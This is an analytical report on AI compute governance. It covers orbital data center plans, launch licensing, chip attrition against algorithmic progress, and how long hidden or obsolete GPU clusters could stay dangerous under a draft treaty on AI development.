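SpaceX has the largest plans. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies in the United States, approved its request for up to one million data center satellites, called Starmind. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). SpaceX's own schedule is faster. According to Tunguz, SpaceX planned its first AI satellites for 2028 in the filing for its stock market listing. NVIDIA has since announced a first launch in 2027 for its joint system with SpaceX.

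SpaceX appears to intend to replace whole satellites. According to its technical filing, each satellite would carry enough fuel either to re-enter and burn up in the atmosphere or to move to a disposal orbit around the Earth or the Sun. The FCC noted that the company also plans different versions of the hardware for different orbits.

SpaceX designs its Starlink internet satellites to last about five years. If the data center satellites lasted as long, a full constellation would need 200,000 replacements a year. SpaceX expects more than 99 percent of disposals to succeed, Converge Digest reported, but a 1 percent failure rate would still leave 2,000 dead satellites in orbit each year.

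Old satellites may also be harder to dispose of than SpaceX hoped. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reported that the FCC accepted the debris plan only for altitudes below 600 kilometers, although nearly all the satellites in SpaceX's proposed layout would fly higher. The agency put off deciding whether dead satellites could be left in high orbits or in orbit around the Sun. Canales, who formerly worked at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the application, expects a pilot fleet at most.

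Limited launch capacity supports that doubt. SpaceX says its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year would take thousands of launches a year. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, and Starship had reached orbit only twice. In four independent cost models that Canales reviewed, computing costs about 1.5 to more than 3 times as much in orbit as on the ground. SpaceX warned investors that the business "may not achieve commercial viability", according to a Reuters report cited by Gizmodo.

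A single cluster would need far fewer launches. If each Starship carried 100 tonnes, replacing all the nodes of a 100-megawatt cluster every four years would take 12 or 13 launches a year. A 1-gigawatt cluster would take 125 a year, or most of the launches now approved.

Google's Suncatcher project would put the company's TPUs on satellites flying in close formation, with a planned mission of five years. In a proton-beam test, a TPU's memory began to show errors at nearly three times the radiation dose expected over those five years. The result is encouraging for how long the chips could physically last, but the test didn't cover vibration, cooling failures or debris. The project reached the prototype stage in October 2026, when Google launched a satellite.

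Starcloud also expects its satellites to last about five years, in line with the life of their Nvidia chips. Its first satellite has trained a small language model and run one of Google's models. American companies need FCC approval for the radio links to such constellations, and by November 25 the agency had approved only SpaceX's, according to Smith.

If nobody services a satellite during a five-year life, it will fall behind about as far as the cluster in the worked example above. This may be acceptable for SpaceX or Google, because they can keep launching new satellites alongside the old ones. If an operator could launch only once, its cluster would fall steadily behind.

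### Jurisdiction and launch licenses

Laws apply both in orbit and on the seabed. Coastal states control commercial installations on the seabed up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and Natick was well within that limit, close to the Scottish coast. Farther out, an operator would still need ships, ports and a source of power.

Under the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and can order the owner to shut the cluster down. Other states can't easily board or seize a satellite, but they can track it, so an orbital cluster would be a poor choice for an owner who depends on secrecy.

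The owner also needs permission for the rockets that carry replacements. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches. KeepTrack reported in *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing* that the agency had approved Starship launches from Kennedy Space Center in Florida. SpaceX argued in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that the FCC need not review the environmental effects of launches because the FAA, NASA and the military already do.

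These reviews cover issues such as safety, debris, radio interference and the environment. They don't currently limit which AI models an orbital cluster may run, though a government could add such a condition. One license can cover many launches, so an operator may not need a new decision each time, but the government can suspend the license between launches. A state that wants the cluster to exist will presumably approve the launches, so licensing constrains private operators much more than it constrains the few states with their own rockets.

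How often an operator has to pass the checkpoint depends on how it replaces hardware. Unserviced satellites need no further launches until their mission ends. Turyshev's serviced cluster saves mass, but its stock of spares is planned around a delivery every six months, or ten in five years. If each delivery had an independent 95 percent chance of going ahead, the chance of all ten going ahead would be about 60 percent. A missed delivery wouldn't shut the cluster down, but without further deliveries it would eventually run out of spares and age like an unserviced satellite.

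## What an ageing cluster can still do

An operator that can't replace its chips will fall behind the frontier, but the cluster may still do everything its owner wanted. It may only have to train one model, which will outlast the chips. Better software can also let old chips do more in a year than they did when new.

### A cluster may need to work only once

Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, which is about 1 terabyte for the best openly available models. The owner can copy this file and run the model on chips bought later or on someone else's chips.

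Suppose the owner of the reference cluster trains one model for 90 days. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the run would use

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is nearly 800 times the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and about 150 times their estimate of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. If the cluster did useful work only 44 percent of the time, the share Salpekar and colleagues found when every chip has to restart together, the run would still be almost 70 times as large as OpenAI's. About 250 chips would fail during the 90 days at an attrition rate of 1 percent a year, and about 2,200 at 9 percent, but neither loss would stop the run.

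Chip failures matter even less once training ends, because running one copy of a model takes few chips. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a 1-terabyte model. Even if chips lasted only three years on average, 16 of the original 100,000 would still be working after 26 years, according to the attrition formula. The formula is not reliable that far ahead, but the owner is very unlikely to run out of chips for a single copy.

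Seizing the cluster after training may also be too late. Developers routinely save many intermediate copies of a model on different machines, and Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem. A government could destroy every chip at a site without knowing whether a copy had been moved elsewhere.

Some owners do not need to train a model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. An owner who downloads such models gets a more capable one every few months without buying hardware.

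Other uses do require a large cluster year after year. A single copy of a model can't read the messages of a whole population or do the work of thousands of researchers. Some models also give better answers when they run for longer, which takes more computing per question. The number of chips that still work limits all of these uses, and training ever larger models requires new chips as well.

### What happens when the supply stops

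Scher and colleagues treat chip sales as a short-term concern because chips last only a few years. They worry more about chip factories, since a country might join the treaty, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

A country that buys 100,000 chips that each last five years gets 500,000 chip-years of computing. A factory that makes 100,000 of these chips a year for 20 years provides 10 million chip-years. The draft treaty therefore presumes approval for chip sales between members but requires its governing council to agree to each sale of chipmaking equipment.

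The same reasoning suggests that a government could cut off new chips and wait for hidden ones to fail. The wait would depend on how many chips are hidden and how fast they fail. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million accelerators worldwide, of which it could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. If all of those were hidden and no more were added, about 905,000 would still work after ten years at 1 percent annual attrition. At 9 percent, about 407,000 would still work, as many as in four reference clusters.

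"A few years" therefore fits the economic life of chips better than their physical life. The draft treaty would probably lengthen economic life too, because it would restrict research into more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. If new chips stopped improving, they would no longer make old ones uneconomic, and owners would have little reason to discard a working H100.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would give members 120 days to locate and register existing clusters, rather than relying on chips to fail. Members would also have to treat broken and retired chips as working until officials certified their destruction. Cutting off the chip supply would mainly stop hidden stocks from growing.

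### More computing from the same chips

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. They call the result effective computing, which is physical computing multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method halves the operations a model needs, a cluster's effective computing doubles, even though its chips are no faster.

If N₀ chips fail at a yearly rate λ while algorithms improve at a yearly rate a, effective computing after t years is

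N₀ · exp((a − λ)t).

Here a is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor, so a tenfold improvement means a = ln 10 ≈ 2.303. That is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. With 1 percent attrition, the reference cluster's effective computing after one year would be

100,000 × exp(2.303 − 0.01) ≈ 990,000 H100s.

After a year, the cluster could train a model that would initially have needed 990,000 H100s. After three years, the figure would be 97 million.

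Estimates of a vary widely. Epoch AI's 80 percent credible interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest training run that has reached each level of capability. Its 60-fold estimate depends partly on weights the author chose subjectively.

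| Yearly improvement | Effective computing after 3 years, 1% attrition | Effective computing after 3 years, 9% attrition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4 times the original | 3 times |
| 2-fold | 8 times | 6 times |
| 3-fold | 26 times | 21 times |
| 10-fold | 970 times | 763 times |
| 50-fold | 121,000 times | 95,000 times |

Attrition hardly matters in any row. Even at 1.6-fold improvement, the cluster would lose effective computing only if half its chips failed within 18 months.

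The higher rows are hard to believe for a cluster of fixed size. Epoch AI notes that the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs but came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between them. It offers two explanations, both relevant to an owner who cannot get new chips.

Some methods save more computing in larger training runs. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. As companies trained larger models, they gained more from the same invention, and these growing gains looked like the result of a steady stream of new inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if training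 runs hadn't grown. The reference cluster is large enough to benefit from existing methods of this kind, but its owner can't get further gains by making the runs bigger.

The other explanation is better data. AI companies spend billions of dollars on it, and an isolated owner may not be able to match them. However, some of this data consists of answers from stronger models, which developers use to train weaker ones. This technique, called distillation, can take very little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute used to train that model. An owner who can still get answers from frontier models could therefore improve their own models faster than one who works alone.

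An improvement of between 1.6-fold and threefold a year seems reasonable for an isolated owner, and one who can copy others could improve faster. A team that keeps using its original training software gets no improvement, and some new methods may not suit old chips. Still, on any of these estimates, an ageing cluster whose owner keeps adopting new methods can train better models every year.

### Gaining capability while losing rank

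Frontier companies use better algorithms too, and they buy more chips. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) adapt others' earlier work on data efficiency to separate two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same spending buys better performance over time. Those who spend most therefore stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread.

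In their model, spending i buys f_h(i) operations, and those operations produce a performance of

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Hardware and algorithms both improve over time. An owner who can't buy new chips misses the hardware improvements but can still benefit from better algorithms.

In September 2024, the reference cluster would have matched the largest AI data center. By November 2026, it would have had less than 7 percent of the capacity of the largest at that time. Over those 26 months, its effective computing would still have grown almost threefold at an improvement rate of 1.6-fold a year, 11-fold at a rate of 3, and over 140-fold at Epoch AI's best guess of 10.

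If everyone has the same algorithms, a cancels out of the comparison. The cluster's computing relative to the frontier then changes by a factor of

exp(−λt) / gᵗ

after t years, where g is the frontier's yearly growth. At the growth rates used earlier for the cost of keeping pace, the cluster keeps only about 3 to 10 percent of its starting share after three years. Some companies are expanding even faster. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion in a single quarter.

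A low rank doesn't necessarily mean a long delay. The reference cluster has one fifteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in November 2026. If its owner started with the same algorithms, its effective computing would reach that site's November 2026 level in

ln 15 / (a − λ)

years. With 1 percent attrition, that is about 1.2 years at tenfold yearly improvement, 2.5 years at threefold and 6 years at 1.6-fold. By then the frontier would have moved on, but the owner could train the kind of model that only the largest site could have trained before.

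Rank also matters less for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits. Software has done this with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader gains almost nothing from more computing. But in direct competition, such as trading or a lawsuit, even a small advantage over a rival can be worth a great deal.

### A language model on $60 chips

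Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), most of them at the University of Cambridge, tested what obsolete chips can do by building a cluster in Britain from 128 used V100s. The processors, memory and motherboards of this "DumpsterCluster" were also second-hand. They bought the GPUs in 2024 for about $200 each and spent about $32,000 in all. By March 2026, a V100 cost about $60 in bulk and the whole cluster about $22,000. The researchers put the price of a new system with eight B200s at $600,000.

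Their main test used a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, or weights. The model doesn't fit in one V100's 16 gigabytes of memory, so they divided its layers, the successive steps through which it processes text, among several GPUs. Each GPU computes its own layers and passes the result to the next. This suits old chips because little data has to travel between them. The team had the servers' ordinary processors handle the transfers to avoid interrupting the GPUs.

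| Hardware | Hardware price used in the comparison | Llama 70B, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 128 used V100s | $7,680 | 1,512 |
| 8 used A100s | $46,400 | 8,642 |
| 8 used H100s | $148,000 | 19,885 |
| 8 new B200s | $600,000 | 37,045 |

At 1,512 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, the 128 V100s would process about 130 million a day, enough for many users, though eight B200s are over 24 times as fast. The V100 figure is exactly eight times the speed Cao and colleagues report for 16 GPUs, so it probably represents eight copies of the model running side by side. With a smaller Llama model of 8 billion parameters, the V100s handled 3.6 times as many tokens as a single B200.

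The cluster's main weakness is its electricity cost. At Chinese prices, the power to generate a million tokens from the larger model costs about 7 cents on the V100s and less than 0.2 cents on the B200s. Cao and colleagues add the purchase price, spread over three years, and get totals of 12 cents for the V100s and 17 cents for the B200s. But their V100 figure counts only the GPUs, while the B200 price covers a complete system. Counting the full $22,000 for the V100 system would raise its total to about 22 cents, more than the B200s' 17.

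The used chips were also reliable enough. In a year of operation, Cao and colleagues recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 of them with resets. They had to replace five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. One GPU in 128 is about 0.8 percent, but with only one failure, the true rate could be as high as about 4 percent. The team had stress-tested the used chips beforehand and rejected unsuitable ones, and it recommends about 10 percent spare capacity.

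The experiment shows that good engineers can run a capable model on chips that large companies have thrown out. The 128 V100s have 2 terabytes of memory in total, so a 1-terabyte model would fit in principle, though it would probably run much more slowly. The experiment does not show that such a cluster could train a frontier model.

In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues set the limit for unmonitored clusters at 16 H100-equivalents, partly because 16 H100s cost about $500,000, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. But 128 V100s have the same peak speed as 16.2 H100s, so a cluster just above the limit can cost $22,000, which many more people could afford.

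### How much of the falling price reaches old chips

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost at which AI models could reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In individual cases it can fall faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

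An owner of old chips gets only part of this benefit, because the 13-fold figure includes better software, better hardware and lower prices. Dividing it by the 1.45-fold yearly improvement in hardware performance per dollar leaves about 9. Some of that comes from competition between sellers, which doesn't make anyone's chips more productive. *The Price of Progress* tried to exclude the effects of competition and hardware by looking only at open models and adjusting for hardware prices, and put the remaining algorithmic gain at about threefold a year. At that rate, and with 1 percent attrition, the same chips could answer 26 times as many questions of a given difficulty after three years.

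Harder work may not get cheaper in the same way. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more tokens for each task. The result depends on the choice of benchmarks, and leaving out those that models may have seen in training changes the yearly rate by 0.49 log points.

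These findings are compatible. Roodman holds the score fixed, so his figure applies to an owner who wants to do the same work more cheaply. An owner who wants the newest models to complete long tasks may need more computing per task, which would be hard to supply with old chips.

### Falling requirements and hidden clusters

Better algorithms also make limits on computing less effective. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 H100s today and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, governments have to find ever smaller clusters. The table shows how long the required cluster takes to shrink at several rates of progress, assuming the length of the training run stays the same.

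| Yearly fall in required computing | Years until 10,000 H100s are enough | Years until 1,000 are enough | Years until 100 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.9 | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Koopmanschap and Barten, who examined which controls would fail first, conclude that finding hidden clusters becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

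Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examined satellite images and found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level. The evidence for the 10,000 figure is therefore thin, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

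They expect controls on new chips to hold up better. Only a few companies make the most advanced processors, memory and manufacturing equipment, so inspectors can track chips from the factory however few a dangerous cluster needs. But those controls do nothing about chips that people have already hidden.

For such chips, the question is whether they fail before the requirement falls to meet them. If a hidden cluster has N₀ chips and a dangerous training run now needs R₀, the cluster becomes large enough after

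ln(R₀/N₀) / (a − λ)

years. Take a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s and a requirement of 100,000. At threefold yearly progress, the wait is 4.2 years with 1 percent attrition and 4.6 years with 9 percent. Much worse hardware delays the danger by only four months.

If progress nearly stopped, attrition would matter a great deal. At a 5 percent yearly improvement, a cluster that lost 1 percent of its chips a year would take more than a century to meet the requirement. One that lost 9 percent a year would never meet it, because its chips would fail faster than the requirement fell. Short hardware life can therefore support a treaty only if the treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues propose such restrictions too, though they do so because even consumer computers would eventually be dangerous without them.

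Enforcing research limits may be harder than tracking chips. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method. He considers the spread of untracked hardware difficult but not impossible to undo. A sufficiently capable model could also do AI research itself, so an ageing cluster running many copies of it might improve its own algorithms without outside help.

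### Which harms depend on keeping pace

Whether an old cluster stays dangerous depends partly on whether people with better models can prevent the harm. Cyberattacks are the clearest case where they might. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could use their models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. An attacker whose models are two years behind would then find mostly flaws that defenders already know about. The fixes protect only those who install them, and Scher and colleagues expect a period when AI can attack important systems that nobody has yet secured.

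Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favor the attacker even when defenders have superior models. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology for the same reason. If a model can give dangerous help with a biological weapon, a better model elsewhere doesn't make that help less useful. The attacker would still need materials and laboratory skills, but could run the model on a few old chips.

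A government that uses AI to monitor its own population doesn't have to keep pace either, because the people it watches usually have no comparable system to protect them. But it needs computing power every day, so chip failures and electricity costs would limit it more than obsolescence. At a well-run site, better software could more than make up for the chips that fail.

Short hardware life is a much greater obstacle for an operator who wants to beat the leading companies in the market or match a rival state's military AI. An operator whose cluster improves threefold a year still loses if competitors improve faster. If frontier companies are free to continue, they would also probably build the first superintelligent system before the owner of an ageing cluster could.

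If a treaty halted frontier AI development, a hidden cluster would no longer fall behind, and defenders would also stop getting better models. The cluster's owner could spend years on a training run that the leading companies would once have finished in months. One successful run would be enough to bring about the danger that most concerns Scher and colleagues.
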